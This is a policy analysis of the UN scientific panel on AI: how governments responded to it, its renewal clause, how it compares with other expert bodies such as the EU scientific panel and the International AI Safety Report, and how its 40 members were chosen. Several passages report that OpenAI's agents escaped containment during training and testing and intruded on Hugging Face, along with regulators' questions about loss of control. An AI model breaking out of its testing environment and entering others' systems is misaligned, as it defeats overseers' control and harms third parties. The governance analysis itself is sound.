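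On the second day the European Union attached "particular importance" to the Panel's work, and Ireland called it vital. The representative of the United States, which had voted against the Panel's membership in February, did not mention the Panel. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records her argument that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work. She said that industry has an intimate knowledge of the state and direction of AI development that government lacks. The Panel exists to narrow that gap, although its members depend on what companies choose to publish. China's minister did not mention the Panel either, though the Group of 77 and China had welcomed the report that same morning.

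Governments differed most clearly over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, the Group of 77 and China, or a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law. Uruguay's diplomat also delivered the Group of 77's statement, which presumably left out human rights because it had to represent a large and divided bloc.

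The speakers also disagreed about rules. Luxembourg's prime minister wanted binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short. His example was military AI, the one field the Panel may not study. Eswatini asked for auditable rules, and Indonesia called for "capacity before compliance". The Panel had reported that it could not tell whether existing governance instruments work. That finding bears directly on this disagreement, but neither these speakers nor the American representative mentioned it.

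Nearly everyone could support wider access to AI. EJIL: Talk! describes this as the one recurring theme that fits the UN's development work and might produce commitments. The Panel also had the most to add on this subject, because two of its working groups had warned that access alone does not bring benefits.

### The Co-Chairs' summary and the brief that missed it

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the first Dialogue, released their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

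- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills call for sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- AI is too large a matter for any one state or firm to govern by itself, and the UN, to which every country belongs, is a natural place to cooperate on it.

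The first area resembles what the Panel said, but developing countries had been saying similar things for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the science had an influence. None of the four areas covers testing advanced models or losing control of them, though Guterres had put safety first among his priorities and Bengio had spent much of his speech on it.

*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, attributes this to the forum's universality. Every country takes part on formally equal terms, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than what every country will accept. That explanation seems right but incomplete, because a summary is not a negotiated text, and its writers could have reported a finding that only some governments had taken up. They did record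 disagreement over most of the subject, noting that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

The Panel published its brief on AI agents and loss of control thirteen days after the summary, too late for the first Dialogue and more than seven months before the second. Governments took up the subject elsewhere. On 23 September, France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, convened ministers to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In the General Assembly's debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers brought up AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

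There was plenty of demand for evidence in September, but none of it came through the channel the Assembly had designed. If the Panel's Co-Chairs timed one of the twice-yearly updates to follow an urgent brief, governments could question them about the brief within weeks, and the resolution would not need amending.

### The February 2026 vote and the charge of overreach

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus in August 2025, which means that no member asked for a vote, though some may have disliked the text and let it pass. Six months later, the United States asked for a vote on the list of Panel members, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Two countries abstained, including Ukraine, which supported the Panel but objected to one nominee. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no vote.

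According to the UN record of the meeting, the United States objected to more than the names on the list. Its representative, speaking "with sovereignty in mind", objected to the establishment of the Panel "as currently constituted". She wanted the UN to keep to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance, which she contrasted with technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century.

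The charge that the UN is overreaching is legally weak. Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, answered it in Geneva by quoting the UN Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural or humanitarian problems. The Charter also tasks the Assembly with initiating studies in such fields, and a yearly summary of research fairly clearly counts as one. Even the narrower American list includes human rights, one of the Panel's seven subjects.

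The fear of where the process might lead is better supported. In Geneva, Guterres said that systems with global reach must meet common standards, Luxembourg spoke of binding rules, and Bahrain described early work towards studying a global AI treaty. The Panel proposed none of these things, but someone who expects a scientific panel to lead to regulation could cite all three statements. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States will evidently take part in discussion but resist turning it into common rules.

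The other governments that spoke in February supported the Panel, but for reasons that are not entirely compatible. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and recalled that the bloc had called for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance. China, speaking for itself, wanted the Panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and fifteen other countries, including Canada, Australia and South Korea, stressed scientific excellence and independence. The British representative urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures.

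Of the three tests, the Group of 77 and China were mainly asking the Panel to meet relevance and legitimacy, and the EU and Britain credibility. The Panel can serve both groups for a while, as its first report did by covering nearly everything. If it had to choose between another chapter on development and a deeper one on testing advanced models, it would disappoint part of its majority.

### The renewal clause

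The Panel's future depends on the last paragraph of the resolution, under which the continuation of the terms of reference of both the Panel and the Dialogue "may be considered and decided upon" during the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's eighty-second session. Members of the Panel serve until 11 February 2029, about seventeen months after the review.

The word "may" leaves it unclear what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. The Panel might carry on, because the resolution contains no expiry date, or it might lapse, because a clause about deciding on continuation implies that continuation needs a decision. The first reading fits the text better, and it also fits the three-year terms, which would be odd for a body due to lapse halfway through them. Even then, the question of continuation would return in February 2029, when all 40 terms end, because the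 resolution describes a single round of selection and no procedure for the next.

The Assembly could also end the Dialogue and keep the Panel, but the Panel would still be required to present an annual report at a meeting that no longer existed. If the Assembly moved the presentation to one of its own sessions, the Panel would no longer reach the companies and civil society groups that attend the Dialogue, but it would address a body that can adopt resolutions.

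The Panel looks unlikely to be abolished. The Assembly has no veto and takes most decisions by a simple majority of those voting, and the Panel's opponents had only two votes in February. The greater danger is that its supporters will accept a narrower mandate to restore consensus. American opposition also matters more for the "common understandings", because governments have to agree on those and the resolution includes no alternative if they can't. Seeking that agreement is the job of the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, whom the President of the Assembly appointed on 16 October to chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the Panel's work as a scientific guide for the consultations, but they are not required to.

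The Panel is a standing body in that its duty to report every year has no end date, but without a further decision by the Assembly it may not continue beyond February 2029. The review could change its terms well before then. This may affect what the Panel writes, because its second annual report is due by the May Dialogue, four months before governments consider its future, and members who want it to continue have some reason to avoid offending them. Ressa has said that agreement among 40 people already pulls a text towards the centre, so that the first report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The subject and timing of the September brief suggest that the members are not especially timid.

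The Assembly will have little material on which to base its decision in September 2027. It will have two annual reports, the first of which the panel's members wrote in about six weeks, and any briefs they have produced in between.

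## Other ways of attaching an expert body to an international organisation

The UN AI Panel presents its findings to governments, which do not have to respond. Other expert bodies differ in what legal act creates them, who sets their questions, who receives their answers, and whether the recipient must respond. Among the five arrangements compared here, only the EU's allows the panel to require a decision from its recipient by a deadline, though the recipient may decide to do nothing.

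| Form and example | Legal act | Who sets the questions | Who receives the answers | Must the recipient respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by a state: International AI Safety Report | None; a request from governments at the 2023 summit and a commission from Britain | The chair and writers, after consultation | Governments at the AI summits, and the public | No |
| Groups inside an organisation: OECD experts on AI | An internal OECD decision | OECD committees and staff | The same committees | No, but they wanted the answer |
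| Advice to the organisation's head: chemical weapons advisory board | The Chemical Weapons Convention | Mostly the Director-General | The Director-General, who passes it on to states | The Director-General does so in practice; states need not |
| Statutory panel: EU scientific panel | The AI Act and a 2025 regulation | The AI Office, or the panel itself for alerts | The AI Office and national authorities | Yes, if the panel issues an alert |
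| Network of national institutes | Non-binding statements | The institutes | The institutes and their own governments | No |

### The International AI Safety Report: a commission from one state

The International AI Safety Report began when governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base and Britain, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce one. It has no founding treaty, resolution or statute. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), appeared within seven months, with 75 contributing experts. By comparison, the UN panel's first report came 21 months after the decision to have a panel.

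The advisory panel of government nominees comments on drafts, but the chair has the final say. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list China among the countries with nominees for the latest edition, but not the United States, which had a nominee for the 2025 edition. A government that loses interest in the Report can stop naming anyone, which draws much less attention than the vote the United States called at the UN. The writers also lost less from the US absence than they might have, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text.

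The writers can also change the Report's scope without negotiating. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops the previous edition's treatment of bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues explain that the narrower scope lets the Report complement the UN AI Panel. No agreement between the two bodies required the change, though having the same man as chair of one and co-chair of the other presumably helped.

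Nobody is required to respond to the Report. The closest thing to an obligation is that nominees, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on panel members, "will share and promote the findings" in their own countries. A professor with no official post may find it harder to bring the findings to a minister's attention than a nominee who is a government's chief science adviser.

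Britain still provides most of the support. Of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition, nine work at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and the Crown owns the text. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose a long-term international host. It said that talks under the Global Digital Compact and among the national AI institutes would inform that choice. A year later, the next edition came out with the same host. The arrangement works well enough that no one seems in a hurry to end it, but the Report depends on the British government's continued interest, and a tight UK spending round could force the writers to find a new host at short notice.

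### Expert groups inside the OECD, and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD creates expert groups under its existing powers, so it can start one without a negotiation among states. Its best-known AI group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and worked from September 2018 to February 2019. In May 2019, eight months after the group first met, the OECD's governing council adopted a set of AI principles that drew on its work, and 42 countries signed up immediately. Few expert groups have had their work become an intergovernmental text that quickly, though the principles are not legally binding.

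The group worked quickly because it was part of the OECD, whose members had already decided that they wanted principles. The committee that received the draft had been waiting for it. The experts were advising more than assessing, since they were proposing what governments should endorse. An internal group is probably less useful when the evidence is unwelcome, because the committees that receive its work also decide what it works on next.

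The Global Partnership on AI, which eventually resulted from the Franco-Canadian plan, gave its experts more freedom. It had 15 founding members and later grew to 29. A council of governments oversaw it, while experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Canada supported a centre in Montreal and France supported one in Paris to help the experts with their projects. The OECD hosted the secretariat.

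The groups produced a good deal of practical work. In 2021 they published a roadmap for governments on using AI against climate change, in time for that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. In 2023 members of the responsible AI group argued that a company releasing a powerful generative model should have to supply a reliable way to detect the model's output. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark generated content so that machines can recognise it. Many others were asking for similar rules, so the experts deserve at most some of the credit.

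When the Partnership merged with the OECD's work in July 2024, most of its members already belonged to the OECD, which ran another network of experts on many of the same subjects. The OECD also had committees that could turn a finding into a recommendation, while the Partnership, by design, set no norms. Countries in both were in effect supporting two sets of experts, only one of which had a regular route into policy. The merged partnership has 44 member countries, including Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore, which are not in the OECD but take part on an equal footing. The merger removed the duplication and gave the experts better access to decision makers, but it also ended the hope that the Partnership would become the independent panel that Trudeau and Macron had first described.

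### Advice to the head of an organisation: the chemical weapons board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has joined. The treaty provides for a Scientific Advisory Board so that the OPCW's Director-General can give states specialised advice. The Director-General consults governments and then appoints the board's 25 members, who serve as individuals. The Director-General can also set up temporary working groups on particular subjects, and created one on AI in 2025.

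Most of the Board's questions come from the Director-General, who also receives its reports and sends them on to states, usually with a written response. As an intermediary between the scientists and the governments, a Director-General can ask an awkward question that 193 governments would never agree to ask together. If a Director-General is too timid to ask it, the Board has to raise the matter itself, with no assurance that it will be considered.

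The Board's advice contributed most clearly to a decision about chemicals that act on the central nervous system. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the drugs. The Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and states disagreed for years about whether that exception covered such aerosols. Supporters of the exception described them as a humane alternative to bullets.

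In a report for the treaty's 2013 review conference, the Board advised that "non-lethal" was the wrong word for these chemicals, because toxicity depends on dose. In a crowded theatre, nobody controls how much each person breathes in. Australia, Switzerland and the United States then led a long campaign for a common position. On 1 December 2021, the member states decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with the law enforcement exception.

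The Board did not start that campaign, and the states might have reached the same decision without it. It contributed an authoritative rebuttal of the claim that a careful police force could use the aerosols safely, which left the campaign's opponents with mostly legal and political arguments. The decision came in 2021, about nine years after the advice. The pharmacology of fentanyl had not changed much, so the advice was still as good as when the Board wrote it. Advice about the capabilities of a particular AI model would have been obsolete long before then.

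No organisation devoted to AI has a board of this kind. The UN Secretary-General has a Scientific Advisory Board, set up in 2023, but it covers all of science and no treaty provides for it.

### The EU scientific panel and its power to alert

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of independent scientists to help enforce its rules on general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. The Commission appointed 60 experts, the maximum, on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, the members have nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. At least ten of the 60, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bengio, wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel and the report's contributors are therefore unlikely to differ much about the science, but their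 conclusions can have different consequences.

The panel does much of its work at the request of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It advises on how to evaluate models and which of them to class as posing systemic risk, and it helps national authorities that ask for expertise. It can also issue a "qualified alert" without being asked. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) gives two grounds for an alert. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or that it meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

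More than half of the members must vote for an alert, which means 31 people on a full panel. The panel sets out the facts and its reasons in the alert and sends it to the AI Office over a secure connection. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information from the company, evaluate the model or require changes to it. If the alert is incomplete, the two weeks start only when the panel has supplied what is missing. Before taking any of these measures, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

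This is a much stronger right than the UN AI Panel has, but the regulation leaves some gaps. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses a request from the panel to obtain documents from a company. When it decides not to act on an alert, it only has to close the alert, so the panel might never learn why. The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so those who draft an alert on their own initiative are not paid. The AI Office also helps to run the panel's secretariat, so a panel that wanted to warn about something the office preferred to ignore would rely on staff who work partly for that office.

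Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission originally expected to rely on alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until its full investigative powers arrived a year later. For ten of those twelve months, there was no panel to issue them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after those powers took effect, the AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

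There is no public sign of a qualified alert so far, but the panel has influenced enforcement less formally. On 9 October it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, about loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that members have since contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

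That special meeting took place 85 days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. By then the UN AI Panel, which has no power over anybody, had published a brief. The European questions have more force because a company that gives the AI Office false or incomplete answers can be fined. An alert would have added little, since the AI Office already knew about the intrusion from the news. Alerts are for dangers that the regulator has not noticed or does not want to deal with, and the European panel was not tested on either in its first months.

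Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers rogue models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were in training and testing when they escaped. A narrow reading of the Act would put some of the most alarming behaviour outside the law that the panel helps to enforce. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), also complains that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU has too little capacity to check.

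### The network of national AI institutes

Unlike the other four forms, the national institutes have staff who test models. Britain and the United States founded the first institutes after the Bletchley summit. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent in Seoul in May 2024, and the network of institutes launched in San Francisco that November. The statement is not a treaty, and members choose their own projects, pay for their own staff and report to their own governments.

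Their joint tests have mainly been a way to study testing methods. For the launch, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to see how comparable the results of their procedures were. In 2025 the network tested AI agents in several languages for cybersecurity risks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information, again to learn how to test rather than to rank the models. Expert assessments need this work because a panel can't compare two countries' findings if each has measured something different.

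Llama was also convenient because Meta had published the model, so nobody needed permission to examine it. Testing an unreleased model depends on an agreement between one company and one government. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The British institute has also tested some models before release, sometimes with its American counterpart. Belonging to the network does not give the Kenyan or Australian government a right to see the results of these tests.

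The network therefore has strong evidence but weak legitimacy. At its launch it had one African member and none from Latin America, and China was not a member. It also cannot easily act as a neutral judge, because each institute belongs to a government with companies to promote or rivals to worry about. Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues report generally agreed that independent evaluators are needed beyond the institutes.

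### Does China's new organisation have an expert arm?

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Unlike the AI summits, it could therefore be a parent organisation for an expert body.

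It is unclear whether the organisation will have an expert body. A commentary from the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), written when the organisation was only a proposal, mentioned a technology-sharing platform, an "equity adjustment mechanism" and a "rapid response unit". A rapid response unit would need technical staff, but it would not necessarily assess research. The commentary is also a year old, so it is weak evidence of what the founders signed. The stated emphasis on development and cooperation suggests that training and access to technology will come first.

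If the organisation acquires a scientific panel, its founders will have to decide whether the panel should repeat the UN's work or draw on it. Brazil and Serbia might be useful here, since both also belong to the OECD's partnership. An expert body could also be attached to the international Technology Stability Board for AI that Canada has proposed, though the board is at an earlier stage. The open letter to EU leaders asks them to support it.

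### A worked example: a model that finds too many flaws

Suppose a company is three weeks from releasing a new model when its testers discover that the model finds exploitable flaws in widely used software several times faster than anyone had forecast. Banks, hospitals and power companies run that software. The company knows first under every arrangement. What happens next depends on whom it has agreed to tell and whether they can act before attackers get hold of the model.

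A national institute could know within days, if the company has an agreement with it. The United States has a second route, a voluntary framework created by an executive order of June 2026, under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not mention testing and gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, so it is uncertain how far the institute would be involved. Either way, officials could warn the makers of the vulnerable software and ask the company to wait. The other members of the network might hear nothing until release day. They could run a joint test afterwards, but it would take months to organise and would be most useful for the next model.

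The EU panel would probably find out later but could prompt more action. A company must notify the Commission of a model that crosses the computing threshold, but the amount of computing used in training does not show how good a model is at hacking. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also give the AI Office a safety report around the time of release. The AI Office might share its concerns with the panel, or panel members might notice the danger from the company's published results. If they took a week to gather the facts and another to win 31 votes, and the AI Office used its full two weeks, a decision would come about a month after they noticed. The Commission could then evaluate the model, require safeguards or restrict it in the EU. A month is far too long for a model that anyone can download, because no regulator can recall the copies, but a restriction could still prevent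 a lot of damage if the model runs only on the company's own computers.

News of the model would reach the International AI Safety Report when the company published its results, or slightly sooner through the Report's contacts. The Report could respond before its next annual edition because it also issues shorter updates. *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair, announced one in November 2025, only weeks after the first. An update could inform dozens of governments at once that a forecast had been badly wrong, which is valuable to countries with no institute and no agreement with any company. Including details of the flaws would help attackers, however, and no one would have to act on the update.

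An OECD expert group would take up the matter if it fitted the work the OECD's committees had planned. After a year or so, the group would probably produce guidance on how companies should report such capabilities or disclose the flaws their models find. The guidance would come too late for this model, but it might do more lasting good than a hurried warning if it led governments to hear about the next such model on the same day and in the same terms.

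Advice to the head of an organisation is the hardest route to judge, because no AI organisation has such an arrangement. With one like the OPCW's, a director-general who heard of the model could put a question to the board the next day and bring its answer to member states within weeks. The UN Charter already lets the Secretary-General do something similar by bringing to the Security Council any matter that may threaten international peace. A brief opinion from scientific advisers would make that easier to justify. The Council could still do nothing, and several of its permanent members would have an interest in using the model themselves.

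Much of this example has already happened. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI likewise limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on 9 July. Nothing indicates that an international expert body prompted either step. The US government had early access and influence over the companies, and it acted alone. The voluntary framework it has since set up covers what developers show to Washington and gives other governments no right to know, although their hospitals and banks run much the same software.

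## How members are chosen

Governments with no testing institute and no agreement with an AI company must rely on others for information about AI. Many will rely on the UN AI Panel, so it matters who its 40 members are and who picked them.

### From the open call to the vote

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025, and anybody could apply, with or without a government's backing. Its *Open Call for Candidates* invited people with expertise in AI, in its uses (health or agriculture, for example) or in related fields such as ethics and international law. Applicants sent an online form and a CV of up to three pages, in English. The post is unpaid. More than 2,600 people applied, about 65 for each seat.

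According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres announced his 40 nominees, 19 women and 21 men, on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed all of them eight days later.

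The UN General Assembly limited whom Secretary-General Guterres could choose. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN system employees are ineligible. He also had to weigh gender and geography, consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and give "due consideration" to government nominees, which means he must take those nominations seriously but is probably not required to do more.

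The middle of this process is hard to see into. The United Nations' *FAQ* names the criteria but not how the reviewers traded one against another, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether expertise or geography decided a seat. Newsday reports that the American delegate complained of "the non-transparent way" the UN chose the Panel. On this point the complaint seems fair, and the UN could meet much of it by publishing the weights it used and the number of applicants and government nominees from each region. (She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, which no amount of paperwork would cure.)

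The selection process is also awkward because the three bodies that reviewed the candidates provide staff for the Panel's secretariat, so the UN's digital offices helped to choose the experts they now serve. They could not choose their own colleagues, because UN employees cannot sit on the Panel. A selection committee of outsiders would still have been better, because it would have kept the two roles separate, and the draft resolution provided for something close to this until June 2025.

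### Who the 40 are

The counts here come from the short biographies of members in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The table sorts members first by the UN regional group of their listed nationality, and then by where they hold their main post. Türkiye is counted in the Western group, as it is in UN elections. If a biography does not say where the main post is, the table keeps the member in their home region. It also keeps Ressa in Asia because she co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler, although she also teaches at Columbia University.

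| UN regional group | By nationality | By main post | If every region had equal seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including North America) | 15 | 22 | 8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Africa | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 | 8 |

By nationality, Africa has exactly an equal share of seats, but four of its eight members work in Luxembourg, Zürich, Princeton and Canada. These four still know about Africa (Tegawendé Bissyandé, who works in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso), but they work daily with Western colleagues and, presumably, Western computing budgets. Latin America and Eastern Europe have less than an equal share whether members are counted by nationality or by workplace.

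Of the members, 26 work for universities, seven for companies, and three for public research bodies or national programmes. One works for a health non-profit, one is a journalist, and two have no employer listed in their biographies. The companies are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce, Russia's Sberbank, and two smaller firms, Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS.

Expertise is harder to count, because many members work on several things. If the subject that seems most prominent in each biography decides, 26 members work mainly on the technology, including machine learning, language and the ways people interact with computers. Eight apply AI to another field, such as medicine or physics, and six study its effects on society or how to govern it. Another reader might move half a dozen people. The gaps are firmer than the totals. No biography mentions law, and only one mentions economics,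 that of Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of the Singaporean investment fund GIC. Yet the Panel had to weigh conflicting data on jobs in its first report. Only Maximilian Nickel's biography names alignment, the subject of the Panel's first brief, and he works for Meta. (Bengio works on it too.)

### How two committees became one panel

Developing countries at first asked for much more government control. In March 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) and China wanted a plenary of government representatives, a leadership bureau elected by states, and independent scientists in working groups below them. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), from the Costa Rican and Spanish diplomats who ran the talks, had suggested independent experts chosen through open nominations, with a selection committee to oversee them. The bloc's delegate said it "strongly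 rejects" that committee.

The first full draft, dated 19 March, proposed a committee for each side. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. The advisers' seats would be split equally among the regions.

The ICC welcomed the small expert committee as agile enough to keep pace with the technology. Others were concerned about the larger committee of advisers, because the draft did not explain what they would contribute, when, or how much weight it would carry. A group of civil-society organisations warned in Article 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) that the advisers might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. That fear was reasonable, because forty elected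 advisers with no defined role will create one for themselves.

Industry participation was also disputed. CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, called industry representation essential and proposed inserting the word "multistakeholder" before the name of each committee. The groups in CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* wanted to exclude industry-backed people. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a compromise in which a core committee of 15 to 20 experts would have no current ties to industry or government and would answer to a council of states, while each working group could include up to three specialists with industry ties. At least seven of the present 40 members would have been ineligible for that core committee.

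| Text | Structure | Who chooses | Rules on balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March 2025 | 20 experts and 40 advisers | Secretary-General appoints the experts; Assembly elects the advisers | Advisers' seats split equally among regions |
| Revision 1, 15 May | One panel of 40 | An appointment committee of 20 | Leadership posts spread across regions |
| Revision 2, 4 June | One panel of 40 | Secretary-General proposes a "closed list"; Assembly appoints | Geography and gender, with no numerical cap |
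| Revision 3, 24 June | One panel of 40 | The same, without the word "closed" | Two per nationality; no UN staff |
| Revision 4, 17 July | One panel of 40 | The same, with no mention of governments' nominations | Two per affiliation; no UN staff |
| Adopted text, 26 August | One panel of 40 | The same, with governments' nominations restored | Two per nationality or affiliation; no UN staff |

Revision 1 merged the committees and brought in the outside selectors. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, an appointment committee of 20 would pick 40 people. States would nominate ten of the committee's members, and the Plenary on AI, a new UN body, would elect them. The Secretary-General would appoint the other ten. This divided power fairly but required creating a new body to elect half the committee.

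A new draft three weeks later removed both the committee and the Plenary. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the replacement "more state-centric", which is only partly right. States lost their ten seats among the selectors, though they kept a vote on the finished list, and most of the power over individual names passed to the Secretary-General. The criticism was stronger on the role of outsiders, who did lose their part in the selection. The Group of 77 did not support the new draft either.

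The later changes concerned who could be on the list. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that they wanted a light form of government guidance and a larger part in nominating experts, while the richer countries fervently opposed any channel for government influence. Some of that resistance probably came from earlier negotiations. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that China had worked with the Group of 77 in the Global Digital Compact talks to promote state-centric governance.

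In the final text, developing countries gave up the plenary and the elected bureau in exchange for a promise of geographic balance, a nationality cap and a mention of their nominations. They seem to have been content with the result, since in February the Group of 77 (2026) praised the Secretary-General's efforts at broad geographical representation.

The March draft allowed members a second term and gave the first experts only two years, so that new members would overlap with experienced ones. The adopted text dropped the staggering, so all 40 members' terms end on the same day.

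### Who elects the leaders

In the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, every member government sits in a plenary. Oweke explains that the plenary decides the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest and approving reports, and a bureau administers them. Governments appoint the bureau. In February 2025, the Group of 77 asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", in which states would elect the bureau and its seats would be shared fairly among regions.

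The UN AI Panel's members elect two Co-Chairs, of whom one must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one, and can add as many as three Vice-Chairs. These leaders, at most five people, have to do the work of a bureau. Because the Panel must devise its own procedures without guidance from the resolution, they also have to do much of the work of a plenary.

Because the members elect their own leaders, governments cannot use the vote to reward a loyal candidate or block an inconvenient one. If states had voted, they might well have passed over Ressa, a campaigner for press freedom. But when a report is unwelcome, governments have less reason to defend leaders they did not choose. The members also voted on 3 March, only 19 days after their appointment, when many of them can hardly have known one another. They may have relied on reputation in choosing Bengio, a Turing Award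 winner, and Ressa, a Nobel laureate.

### What the nationality cap does

Most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China. The cap limits those two countries to a combined four members, a tenth of the Panel, and they have four. The American members, both university professors, are Vipin Kumar, who works on AI for scientific discovery, and Martha Palmer, who specialises in computational linguistics. The Chinese members are Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, and Haitao Song, whose biography describes work between research, industry and policy.

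Most of the members' knowledge of American companies comes from people who are not American. Joëlle Barral, who works at Google DeepMind, is French, Nickel is German, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, is Ethiopian. Eleven members hold a post at an American university or company, and nine of them are not American. No member from outside China lists a post there. Because the cap counts only nationality and American institutions recruit worldwide, it restricts China's presence much more than America's.

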